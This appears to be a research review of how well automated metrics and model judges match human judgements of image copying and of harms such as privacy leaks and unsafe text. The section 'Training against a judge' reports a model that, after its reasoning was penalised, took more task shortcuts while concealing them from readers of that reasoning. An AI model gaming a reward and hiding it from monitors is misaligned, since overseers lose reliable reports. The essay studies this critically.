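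The claim about false negatives comes from an appendix by Wang, Chen and colleagues. They calculated the average distance from generated images to five real pictures of Spider-Man and showed two cases in which the image with the stronger infringement was further away. With the stronger infringement listed first, the pixel distances were 0.1625 and 0.1529, and the LPIPS distances were 0.7786 and 0.7593. A threshold between the distances in either pair would miss the clearer copy and flag the weaker one.

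Both examples involve metrics that should handle a new pose especially badly. They justify the researchers' decision to use people in their own study, but they don't show how often SSCD or DINOv2 would miss a character.

The same paper contains some better evidence about how often a vision-language judge misses copies, although it isn't presented that way. The paper's mitigation redraws an image only if GPT-4V detects a protected character. Human inspectors found Spider-Man in 76.6% of Stable Diffusion XL's images before the mitigation and 5.8% afterwards. Any copy that GPT-4V missed would still be there, so it missed at most about 8% of them, assuming that the two sets of images were otherwise alike. These figures don't measure false alarms, because the system simply redrew any innocent image that GPT-4V flagged.

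### Tests of newer models

The error rates above come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they are poor estimates for the best models of late 2026. In 2026, Hoag and colleagues returned to Xu and colleagues' task, which is to recognise protected characters and logos in a single picture. They used newer vision-language models, which are much better at understanding images in general. CopyJudge's results on pairs of images still come from GPT-4o.

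Some tests of newer models on related tasks have had mixed results. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied how an image generator represents objects internally. In one experiment, they suppressed features linked to baseball bats and asked three annotators what remained in the picture. The annotators didn't know which features the researchers had changed. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, answered the same question with its reasoning mode off.

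In 114 cases the annotators saw a stick-like object that they no longer recognised as a bat. The model labelled 53 of these as a clear bat. It agreed with individual annotators 49% of the time in this experiment, while the annotators agreed with one another 79% of the time.

This suggests one way false positives could arise. The prompt and the unaltered image, which the model also received, both indicated a bat, and the altered object still had roughly the right outline. The model may have identified the object as a bat from these clues. The annotators had the same clues but were better at judging what was left of the object. A copying judge that compares a generic plumber with an official picture of Super Mario could make a similar mistake, since the picture indicates which character to look for.

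The bat experiment was the exception among the five with three annotators. In the other four, the model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), a vision-language evaluator matched human annotators on 98% of judgements about whether a generated image showed the right target. The test had 100 images, and how impressive 98% is depends on how many of them showed the wrong target.

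*VLIC* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash can also replicate human judgements of ordinary similarity on BAPPS, the dataset behind LPIPS, but that its judgements get noisy when the images are very similar.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of copying in text, also found borderline cases difficult. It used GPT-5-nano to score similarity under EU law, and the scores were more reliable when similarity was very high or very low than when it was in between. The researchers wrote the test pairs themselves to represent each degree of similarity, so even the good results don't show that a copyright lawyer would agree with the scores.

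### Comparing regions instead

AMCR, from Yin and colleagues, tackles partial copying without asking a vision-language model for a verdict. It starts from the generator's attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the prompt is linked to each part of the image. AMCR combines these maps into a mask that gives more weight to strongly linked regions. It then uses CLIP to turn patches of the image into embeddings and averages them according to the mask. Finally, it compares that average, g, with the embedding uⱼ of every patch in the reference picture:

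S = (1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β cos(g, uⱼ))

The best-matching patch dominates this score when β is large. Suppose the reference has three patches, with cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.4, but with β at 10 the score is 0.90. An image that copies only a tower from the reference can therefore get a high score.

The formula adds up the patches without dividing by their number. For example, a reference with 16 patches that all have a similarity of 0.2 gets a score of 0.48. A threshold would therefore have to take the number of patches into account.

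The mask also marks the regions that the prompt influenced most, which aren't necessarily the copied ones. If a user asks only for a harbour and the generator adds a tower copied from a photograph, the mask could give the tower little weight. Outsiders normally can't run AMCR on a commercial generator because they don't have its attention maps.

Yin and colleagues compared AMCR with human judgments only by using existing labels, apparently from D-Rep. AMCR had an accuracy of 73.5% and an F1 score of 57.4%. Their results for pixel distance imply that about 28% of the pairs were copies, so always answering "not a copy" would have been about 72% accurate. AMCR seems to catch more copies than CopyJudge but also to raise more false alarms, though the comparison isn't direct because the two papers' figures for SSCD differ somewhat.

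They also report results on image pairs from LAION-5B, a very large web collection, but don't say who labelled the pairs. AMCR's accuracy there was 59.3%, only two points above SSCD's. Some of the other figures in that test can't be right if F1 has its usual definition. Pixel distance has an accuracy of 30.7% and an F1 of 57.3%, but the highest F1 possible at that accuracy is 47%.

None of this tests the most important claim about AMCR, that it finds small copied regions that whole-image metrics miss. Testing it would require image pairs in which people had marked the copied part. Yin and colleagues nevertheless use the regional score for detection and also train the generator to lower it.

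## When one metric supplies the labels, the target and the result

When researchers train a generator to lower a similarity score, as Yin and colleagues did with AMCR, a low score is weak evidence that the generator copies less. The problem is harder to spot when researchers use a metric to decide which images count as copies, or when they use it to choose a method's settings and then report the method's score on it as the result.

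### A false-alarm guarantee built on SSCD labels

A diffusion model builds a picture in steps, so a developer could stop it partway if the picture is turning into a copy. Jing, Hsu and colleagues built an alarm for this purpose in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026). At each of 18 steps, a small network uses measurements from inside the model to estimate the probability that the finished picture will be memorised. The alarm goes off if any estimate exceeds a threshold.

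Running 18 checks on each picture raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 5% chance of one, 60% of innocent pictures would set off the alarm. Jing and colleagues therefore set the threshold using only the highest of the 18 estimates for each picture. They ranked the highest estimates for 383 innocent pictures from lowest to highest and used the 365th as the threshold. When a new innocent picture from the same generator is added to the ranking, its highest estimate is equally likely to take any of the 384 places. Only 19 of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 19/384, or 4.9%.

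This argument is sound, and the tests agreed with it. False-alarm rates averaged 4.4% and 5.0% for two kinds of internal measurement, and the alarm caught more than 99% of memorised pictures. But "innocent" and "memorised" are labels based on SSCD. The researchers generated 25,000 tiny pictures and labelled each by its highest SSCD score against the training set:

| Highest SSCD score | Label | Pictures |
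|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Generalised (innocent) | 5,104 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Excluded | 17,015 |
| Above 0.9 | Memorised | 2,881 |

So a picture that SSCD would score below 0.5 is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm. Jing and colleagues state that this guarantee doesn't cover the middle group, which is 68% of the output.

The "memorised" label is probably mostly right. The training set included 50 extra copies of each of 100 pictures, so those pictures made up about 9% of it. If the generator reproduced them about as often as they appeared in training, they would make up about 9% of its outputs, which is close to the 11.5% labelled as memorised.

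The excluded middle group is a bigger problem because many of its pictures are probably original. At the common threshold of 0.5, 80% of all outputs would count as copies, far more than the repeated pictures could explain. If all the excluded pictures were original and the alarm went off for 30% of them, the false-alarm rate across all original pictures would be 24%, and the guarantee would still be true.

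Errors in the "innocent" label can also make the alarm itself worse. Let m be the share of pictures labelled innocent that people would call copies. The measured false-alarm rate is:

F = (1 − m) × (alarm rate on originals) + m × (alarm rate on mislabelled copies)

If m, the share of images labelled as originals that are really copies, is 10%, a perfect alarm has a measured false-alarm rate of 10%, because it flags every mislabelled copy and no true originals. To lower that rate to 5%, the researchers would have to raise the threshold until the alarm missed half of those copies.

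People could supply the labels instead. At a 5% false-alarm level, the procedure needs only 19 innocent pictures to set a threshold, although a few hundred give a steadier one. If people chose those pictures, the guarantee would apply to pictures that people judge innocent. They would still need a metric to find the closest training images, so they could label a copy innocent if the search missed its source.

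### Mitigation measured by a fall in SSCD

Mitigation studies usually take prompts known to trigger memorisation, generate images with and without a new method, and compare the SSCD scores. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) states the usual interpretation, that lower scores mean more effective mitigation.

*You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) presents a method that reduces the influence of the parts of a prompt that attract unusually strong attention inside the generator, and steers the image away from what the unmodified prompt would produce. On 72 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 nearly reproduced a training image, the average SSCD score fell from 0.875 to 0.079. On 143 prompts that led to template memorisation, in which the output closely follows a training image but some details vary, the average fell from 0.776 to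 0.517. The paper includes example images but no human ratings.

The first result is good evidence of less near-exact copying. SSCD is reliable on near-exact copies, and 0.079 is close to the average of 0.074 the researchers found for ordinary prompts. The result doesn't rule out redrawn copies, because SSCD's average on Stable Diffusion's level-5 pairs in D-Rep was almost as low.

Zhao and colleagues also scored the template cases with DINO. A rival method had the lowest SSCD score, 0.479, but came fourth by DINO, while their own method moved from second to first. The SSCD gap between the two was within the margin of error, so the reversal is modest, but it shows that the choice of metric can decide which method looks best. The SSCD scores may also make every method look better than it is, because the researchers reported each method at the settings that gave the lowest SSCD score, provided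 that the images still matched their prompts well enough.

Another 2026 paper shows how much an average can hide. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, reduced the average SSCD score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on memorised prompts from 0.544 to 0.227, again without human raters. They then tried their method on DeepFloyd IF, a different generator, and added a pixel test that compares only the parts of a picture that a known template fixes. The table gives the results for 144 images from each version:

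| DeepFloyd IF | Images matching a template | Average SSCD |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 56 (39%) | 0.199 |
| With mitigation | 29 (20%) | 0.153 |

Someone who saw only the average SSCD score of 0.199 might conclude that the unmodified generator hardly copied. The average also understates the improvement from mitigation, since it fell by less than a quarter while template matches fell by nearly half, from 56 to 29. The pixel test behind those matches may have counted some false ones, though, because the matched template belonged to the prompt in only 30 of the 56 cases without mitigation and 17 of the 29 with it.

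Joo and colleagues also tested a second version of their method. On Stable Diffusion, it had a lower SSCD score than the first version at the settings they compared, but on DeepFloyd IF it reduced template matches only from 56 to 54. The SSCD scores on Stable Diffusion therefore did not predict which version would prevent more template copying on DeepFloyd IF.

The main result in *Broken Memories* is a memorisation rate of 0.0%, meaning no output scored above 0.5. The researchers warn that "quantitative metrics alone can be deceptive" and look at example images. They note that a method can also get a low rate by drawing something unrelated to the prompt. Joo and colleagues' results include a likely example. One rival method cut the SSCD score on Stable Diffusion 2.0 from 0.295 to 0.105, but the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 0.264 to 0.111.

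A fall in SSCD scores can mean that the generator copies less, that it copies in a form SSCD no longer matches, or that its images no longer match the prompt. CLIP scores help detect the third case but don't help distinguish the first two, because a redrawn copy can match the prompt as well as an image that copies nothing.

### CopyJudge as target and test

CopyJudge also uses its judge to reduce copying. If a generated image scores above a threshold, a vision-language model rewrites the prompt, with instructions to make the image more distinct "to achieve a lower score". The generator then makes a new image. This repeats until an image passes or the attempts run out.

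If the developers control the random noise from which the generator starts, they can also train a small network to search for noise that leads to low scores. Its reward is:

R = −log(s)

Here s is CopyJudge's score. Halving s always adds about 0.69 to the reward, whether s falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.4 to 0.2.

The developers tested prompt rewriting on 200 memorised images, with up to ten attempts for each. They compared it with an earlier method that adjusts the prompt's embedding:

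| Method | Average CopyJudge score | Match with the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.869 | 31.65 |
| Earlier method | 0.605 | 28.96 |
| CopyJudge's prompt rewriting | 0.468 | 28.31 |

This test left out the noise search because earlier work had found that these copies appear regardless of the starting noise. In a separate test on famous cartoon characters, the average score fell from 0.810 to 0.673 with the noise search alone, 0.450 with rewriting alone and 0.350 with both.

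The comparison in the table is circular because the rewriting method had up to ten attempts to lower CopyJudge's score, and the developers then used the same score to compare it with the earlier method. The earlier method reduces a signal inside the generator and never uses that score.

Repeated attempts would produce some low scores even if the images never improved. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of copies and its errors are independent, it would pass at least one image in ten attempts for about 65% of prompts, even if every image were a copy. CopyJudge missed more than half of the copies in D-Rep, although it probably does better on near-exact reproductions.

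This calculation could overstate the effect, because a judge that recognises one version of a copy will often recognise the next. But the rewriting of the prompt is guided by the judge's reasons, which could steer it towards the kinds of change that CopyJudge weighs too heavily. For example, CopyJudge gave one pair a low score because of differences in pose and clothes, though people had put the pair at level 5. A rewritten prompt that changed only those details could lower the score a lot without changing people's verdict.

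Selection may have affected the starting scores too. For a test on DALL·E 3, the developers used CopyJudge to strengthen each prompt until its image scored above 0.8 before starting mitigation. Some images may have passed 0.8 partly because of scoring errors, and these would tend to score lower a second time even without mitigation. Rescoring could explain why the reported averages before mitigation were below 0.8 (0.783 for characters and 0.697 for artworks), although some prompts may never have reached 0.8.

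Perceptual metrics are also vulnerable to optimisation, because changes to an image that people barely notice can shift the scores. A program that searches for low similarity scores may therefore find images that people still see as just as similar.

Still, the fall in CopyJudge's score probably reflects some real reduction in copying. The earlier method lowers the score from 0.869 to 0.605 without any access to it, so CopyJudge's own rewriting is not the only thing that reduces the score. The weakest claim is that rewriting works better than the earlier method, since it depends on the difference between 0.605 and 0.468.

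An independent human test could settle that with fairly little work. Raters would see each original beside one output, without knowing the method or the score, and say whether the output contains recognisable material from the original. With 200 originals, three versions of each output and five raters per pair, the test would need 3,000 judgements, which would take about 17 hours at 20 seconds each. If raters called 30% of the outputs from one method copies and 20% from the other, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. CopyJudge includes example images but no ratings of this kind.

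### The case for a shared score

Researchers have good reasons to use the same automatic score. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) uses SSCD with MemBench, a benchmark that standardises prompt variations so that researchers can compare methods fairly. Independent teams can also get similar scores. On 500 memorised prompts, Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 0.524 for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Joo and colleagues measured 0.544. Two human panels might differ by more than that if researchers worded the question differently for each.

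People also can't make this many comparisons by hand. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* checks 2,000 images per method, generated from memorised prompts, against 500 references, which is a million comparisons for each method. Jing and colleagues' search of the training set involved more than a billion.

This is a strong reason to use SSCD to find candidates and try out dozens of settings, but a weaker reason to rely on SSCD alone to show that the final method works, since a few hundred human judgements are enough to test that.

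Papers that use the same score also share its errors. If researchers mostly develop and publish methods that lower SSCD on the same 500 prompts, the published methods will tend to be good at lowering SSCD on those prompts. This could happen even if nobody trains a generator directly on SSCD.

### Checking a mitigation

Researchers can start by adding a second metric that works differently. One that compares patches, for example, could show whether copied material has moved into a smaller part of the picture. DINO differs less from the first metric because it also summarises the whole image, but Zhao and colleagues found that even DINO can change the ranking. A second metric is most informative if nobody has used it to choose settings.

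People should then review a random sample of outputs from each side of the SSCD threshold, both with and without the mitigation. In this invented example, each version of a generator produces 2,000 images:

| | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Images above 0.5 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Images at or below 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,960 |
| Copies in the sample above 0.5 | 95% | 90% |
| Copies in the sample at or below 0.5 | 10% | 15% |
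| Copying rate by SSCD | 50% | 2% |
| Copying rate by human review | 52.5% | 16.5% |

The last row applies each sample's share of copies to the whole group it was drawn from. After mitigation, for example, 90% of the 40 high-scoring images plus 15% of the 1,960 low-scoring images is 330 copies, or 16.5% of all the images. The mitigation in this example removes about two-thirds of the copying, while SSCD shows a reduction of 96%. If people reviewed 200 of the low-scoring images after mitigation, the estimate of 16.5% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 22%. Samples of this size are much more useful here than in a search of ordinary outputs, where missed copies are rarer.

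A user study in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) offers a good model for the question. Participants saw a source image and two images generated from the same prompt with different random starts, one of them a suspected copy. They chose the generated image that "appears to have elements copied from the source". Both should show roughly the same subject, so the subject alone gives little reason to choose either. The researchers had picked the suspected copies themselves, so the study tested whether other people saw the copying, not how often it happens. For a mitigation study, participants should also be able to answer "both" or "neither".

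Researchers should keep at least one judge out of the optimisation and use it only after fixing the method and its settings. If the mitigation already uses a vision-language model, a second one is a weak choice because it can make the same mistakes. A blind human panel is better. If the panel finds copies that the metric missed, researchers should report this before changing the method, then test the new version with new images and raters.

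## What this implies for automated judges of other harms

Developers also use automated judges for other harms, such as leaks of private pictures, dangerous advice and abusive language. Researchers have compared some of these judges with people, which gives direct evidence on whether they have the same problems as copying metrics.

### Privacy

An attacker can sometimes reconstruct private pictures from information that an image classifier leaks. Researchers often measure the damage by comparing each reconstruction with the original using PSNR or SSIM, the pixel-based measures that came last in DreamSim's tests. They treat a closer match as a worse leak.

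In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) tested whether hand-crafted measures such as PSNR agree with people about which reconstructed images are recognisable. They applied four reconstruction methods to many classifiers, using five datasets that ranged from everyday images to faces and closely related classes. Several people judged whether each reconstruction was recognisable. The measures correlated only weakly with these judgements and often contradicted one another, so a defence against reconstruction attacks could score well on PSNR and still leave the pictures recognisable.

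The researchers trained a new metric, SemSim, on the human answers. Its loss, much like DreamSim's, moves a recognisable reconstruction closer than an unrecognisable one to the original. SemSim's scores correlated much better with people's judgements than the older measures did, even on datasets, classifiers and attacks absent from its training.

SemSim's labels record whether people can recognise a reconstructed image, which is what matters for privacy, whereas LPIPS and DreamSim were trained on human judgments of similarity, not copying. This difference is probably a large part of why SemSim works. But, as with DreamSim, training doesn't give a particular distance a fixed meaning. Recognisability also covers different degrees of harm, since a reconstruction that people recognise as a bird reveals much less than one that identifies a patient.

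### Realism

Researchers commonly measure how realistic a generator's pictures are with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the embeddings of a large set of real pictures with those of a large set of generated ones. If each embedding were a single number, the distance would be:

FD = (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)²

If the real pictures have mean μ = 5 and standard deviation σ = 2, and the generated ones have μ′ = 6 and σ′ = 1, the distance is 2. The formula doesn't use human judgement, so whether the result matches what people see depends on the network that makes the embeddings.

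For *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants, who looked at one picture at a time and said whether it was real or generated. The pictures came from 41 generators trained on four datasets. Diffusion models usually fooled people most often, but FID often ranked an older type of generator above them. When the common metrics used Inception-V3, FID's standard network, none correlated strongly with people's judgements except on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10.

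FID uses Inception-V3, a network that was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. On pictures of faces, the regions that influenced FID most were typically outside the face. When Stein and colleagues replaced the network with DINOv2 and kept the formula, most of the disagreement with people disappeared.

They also tested three metrics that were supposed to detect memorisation. For two of the metrics, they replaced the training pictures with test pictures that the generators had never seen. The scores hardly changed, so these metrics were mostly measuring something else, perhaps realism or a lack of variety. The third metric doesn't use the training pictures, so this test didn't apply, but its scores correlated poorly with the share of memorised images.

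These generators are now old, and their rankings are mainly of historical interest. The researchers advised using the adjusted pixel distance to search for individual memorised images, but *SolidMark* later found that this measure can favour blurry pictures. Comparing with unseen pictures has held up better, and *The Null Is the Hard Part* still relied on it in 2026.

The same kind of check works for judges of text. Researchers can give a safety judge harmless answers written in the style of harmful ones and see whether its score falls. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, found that apologetic or wordy phrasing could change which answers language models rated as safe.

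### Agreement among judges

Model judges can agree with one another and still disagree with people, so a developer without human labels can be misled by trusting several judges when they agree. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, a study of values in generated images, three models judged which of two images expressed a value more strongly. The models agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, but the models' majority choice hardly matched the human majority choice (a kappa of 0.15).

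Agreement can be high because judges share a mistake. Suppose judge i's score is the sum of three independent parts:

jᵢ = t + b + eᵢ

Here t is what people see in the image, b is a bias that all the judges share, and eᵢ is judge i's own random error. If these parts account for 30%, 50% and 20% of the variance in the scores, two judges correlate with each other at 0.80 because they share t and b, but each correlates with t at only 0.55. Averaging over more judges removes the random error but not the shared bias, so even the average of an unlimited number of judges would correlate with t at only 0.61.

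In the values study, the models all tended not to call two images equally strong. The study ruled out a preference for the left or right image by showing each pair in both orders and counting a model's answer only if it stayed the same. In 22 of the 30 pairs where most people chose one of the images, most models chose the same one.

The models did better on the simpler question of whether an image supported a value at all. On 60 images, their majority agreed with the human majority at a kappa of 0.65. The models found 187 of the 286 cases in which people found support, and added only 15 that people rejected. However, the annotators reviewed a list of evidence the models had proposed from each image, which may have steered them towards the models' answers. The kappa was 0.45 against human answers based on a list the models had drawn up without seeing the image.

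Models also agree with one another more than people do about some harmful text. *StereoTales* (2026) found this when 23 language models rated how harmful stereotypes were, and *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found it for harmful posts about US elections. The models may agree more because they make fewer careless mistakes than human annotators, or because they share habits like the one in the values study, and their agreement alone doesn't show which.

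### Safety judges compared with people

Four recent evaluations compared model judges with human labels. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) studies undesirable behaviour in AI responses, *Chain of Risk* (2026) covers models that reason in writing before they answer, *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) covers models that accept audio and images, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) covers mental health counselling.

| Evaluation | What the judge decided | Items with human labels | Kappa with people |
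|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response broke a particular rule | 90 | 0.71 |
| *Chain of Risk* | Whether the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe | 80 | 0.71 for reasoning, 0.74 for answers |
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | Whether a model understood the request, refused it or responded harmfully | 500 | 0.82 overall, 0.78 for harm |
| *MHSafeEval* | Whether a counsellor's reply was harmful | 86–91 | 0.33–0.39 |

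The top three results are much better than CopyJudge's kappa of about 0.35 on D-Rep, and they are close to the level at which people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA*, two people agreed at 0.76, and the gap of 0.05 between that and the judge's agreement with people could easily be due to chance, since there were only 90 items. In *Chain of Risk*, the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. So the poor results on copying don't mean that automated judges are generally poor.

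The comparison in *Omni-SafetyBench* makes the judges look slightly better than they are. It compares the agreement between a majority of five models and a majority of three people (0.82) with the agreement among individual people (0.84). Majority votes are less noisy than individual ones, so five models that judged as well as people should have scored higher than 0.84.

The researchers attributed most of the disagreements about harm to borderline severity or cultural context, and only 12.8% to genuine errors by the models. That analysis covers 39 disagreements, but 89.6% agreement on 500 samples would leave about 52 disagreements. Calling a case borderline is a judgement, so a different reviewer might have counted more of the cases as errors.

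*MHSafeEval* shows why percentage agreement can mislead. Its judge agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of replies, which sounds similar to the 87% in *EUDAIMONIA*. But at 87% agreement, a kappa in the reported range implies that chance alone would produce about 80%. The researchers also left out replies that an expert judged neutral. These were probably among the hardest cases, so the judge might do worse on a full set.

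### Different judges, different verdicts

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six models on 300 responses about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as credit scores and hiring. They also used 56 responses to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. They had no human labels and measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha:

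α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is how often judges disagree, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. On whether the English responses were safe, the results were:

| Responses | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and decisions | 74% | 75% | −0.04 |
| Violence and crime | 92% | 80% | 0.60 |

The middle column follows from the other two. On advice, the judges agreed no more than chance would predict.

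If each response is either safe or unsafe, one judge must be wrong whenever two disagree. The judges' average error rate is therefore at least half their average rate of disagreement, which is 13% for advice and 4% for violence. The true error rates could be much higher, because judges can also be wrong when they agree.

Much of the disagreement on advice seems to be about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly rated them safe. Haiku isn't simply a bad judge, since it was also one of the two judges in *Chain of Risk*, where the judges agreed well with people.

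GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses. As a judge, it gave every response about advice the same safety verdict, almost certainly "safe", in all six languages tested. This could reflect a lenient standard or a bias towards its own writing, and it isn't possible to tell which from the study.

Disagreement among judges matters less if researchers only want to compare systems. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three safety judges agreed at kappas of 0.47 to 0.66, but their averages over many samples showed broadly the same trends. As with copying metrics, a ranking of systems may be usable even when the reported rate of harm isn't. Relying on the ranking is still risky if the judges share a bias that favours one system.

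### When people disagree about harm

People agree on some questions well enough to give an automated judge a clear target. In *Safer or Luckier?*, two specialists compared pairs of responses about child sexual abuse material and agreed on which was safer in 97% of cases. But in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, annotators agreed little about which election posts were satire.

Some disagreement depends on who the raters are. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced a dataset of safety ratings for generated images and compared how different groups rated them. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that the remaining raters marked safe. Women flagged more images than men for every type of harm, including most of the images that men flagged.

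A majority vote can hide such differences. Suppose 30% of raters belong to a group in which 80% see an image as harmful, while 20% of the other raters do. Overall, 38% see harm, so the majority label is "safe". A judge that matches this label counts as correct, even though most of the group disagrees with it.

Raters may also differ in whose safety they consider. *Just a strange pic* (2025) asked people to rate how harmful a generated image was to them and, separately, to others. The gap between the two scores was nearly a third as large among Black annotators as White annotators. The researchers couldn't tell whether the groups pictured different "others" or made different assumptions about how sensitive those people were.

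Researchers usually combine the human ratings of each item into one correct answer and choose the judge that matches these answers most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that this fails when more than one answer is reasonable. Leaving out careless errors, the share of raters who call a comment toxic when they have to choose one answer is:

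p = a + f × b

Here a is the share of raters who think only "toxic" is a reasonable label, b is the share who think both labels are reasonable, and f is the fraction of the second group who choose "toxic". Suppose a is 30%, b is 40% and f is a quarter. Then p, the share of all raters who choose "toxic", is 40%, and a filter that removes comments above 50% leaves the comment up. But 70% of raters consider "toxic" reasonable, so a filter based on that share would remove it.

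A model may also settle ambiguous cases differently from people. If it usually chooses "toxic" when both answers are reasonable, it will seem to disagree with people who would accept either. In a test with five commercial models on toxic language, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for ambiguity. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding "maybe" as an option. Either change would also suit labels for copying, since many partial copies have more than one reasonable answer.

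### Training against a judge

Mitigation studies on copying leave open whether a lower score means fewer copies or copies that the metric no longer detects. A training run at Google gives more direct evidence of a judge that stopped detecting the behaviour it was supposed to catch. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the reasoning a model wrote before answering.

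The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it left out would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and leaving out more of them.

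In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google could detect the problem because it also examined the solutions, which is similar to checking a copying mitigation with human raters after optimising for SSCD. Dragan and Popa cite the result as one example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

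### Where the comparison with copying fails

Judges of copying and of leaked pictures can compare an output with an original, but most harmful text has no original. *RAG-Safety-Bench* did have reference answers, and used them to check whether each response was accurate. Accuracy agreed with the safety judge WildGuard's verdicts at a kappa of 0.67, about as well as WildGuard agreed with another judge. A reference answer can help when a response is harmful because it is false, but not when it gives instructions for making a poison, which are more dangerous if they are accurate.

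A safety judge has no original to compare against, which also removes a source of error. A copy filter may search millions of pictures, and each comparison could produce a false match, whereas a safety judge usually evaluates a response once. False alarms can still build up if the judge applies many rules. With 20 rules and an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, it would wrongly flag 18% of harmless responses.

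The costs of mistakes differ even more. Suppose a judge gives the probability p that an output is harmful, a missed harm costs M, and a false alarm costs F. Blocking the output has the lower expected cost when:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a copy is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block anything with more than a 9% chance of being a copy. If missing a dangerous instruction is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.01%. Few judges give probabilities accurate enough to use such a low threshold, and it could block many harmless responses. A developer might send doubtful cases to a slower, more careful judge instead.

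Small validation studies are also less useful for severe harms. If a judge catches all 80 harmful responses in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 4%. That may be acceptable for copying, where researchers can correct an estimated rate for known errors, but a single missed response containing dangerous instructions could cause serious harm that correcting the rate would not undo.

Text judges have an advantage because developers can give them a written policy, such as a rule about whether financial advice needs a warning. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* checked each response against a specific rule, which probably helped it agree with people who were shown the same rule. A policy could also have settled the disagreement between Haiku and the other judges over whether a model should give regulated advice at all. Settling it this way would not show whether the policy was right, or whose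 view of harm it should follow.

However, judges don't always apply their instructions consistently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined responses that gave a credit score or a hiring decision without any disclaimer. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the Hindi version unsafe because it had no warning, but called the English version safe even though it had none either. In several others, it described a safety violation under "helpfulness" or "warnings" and still marked the response as safe. A program could catch some of these contradictions by comparing the verdict with the judge's other answers, which isn't possible with a single similarity score.
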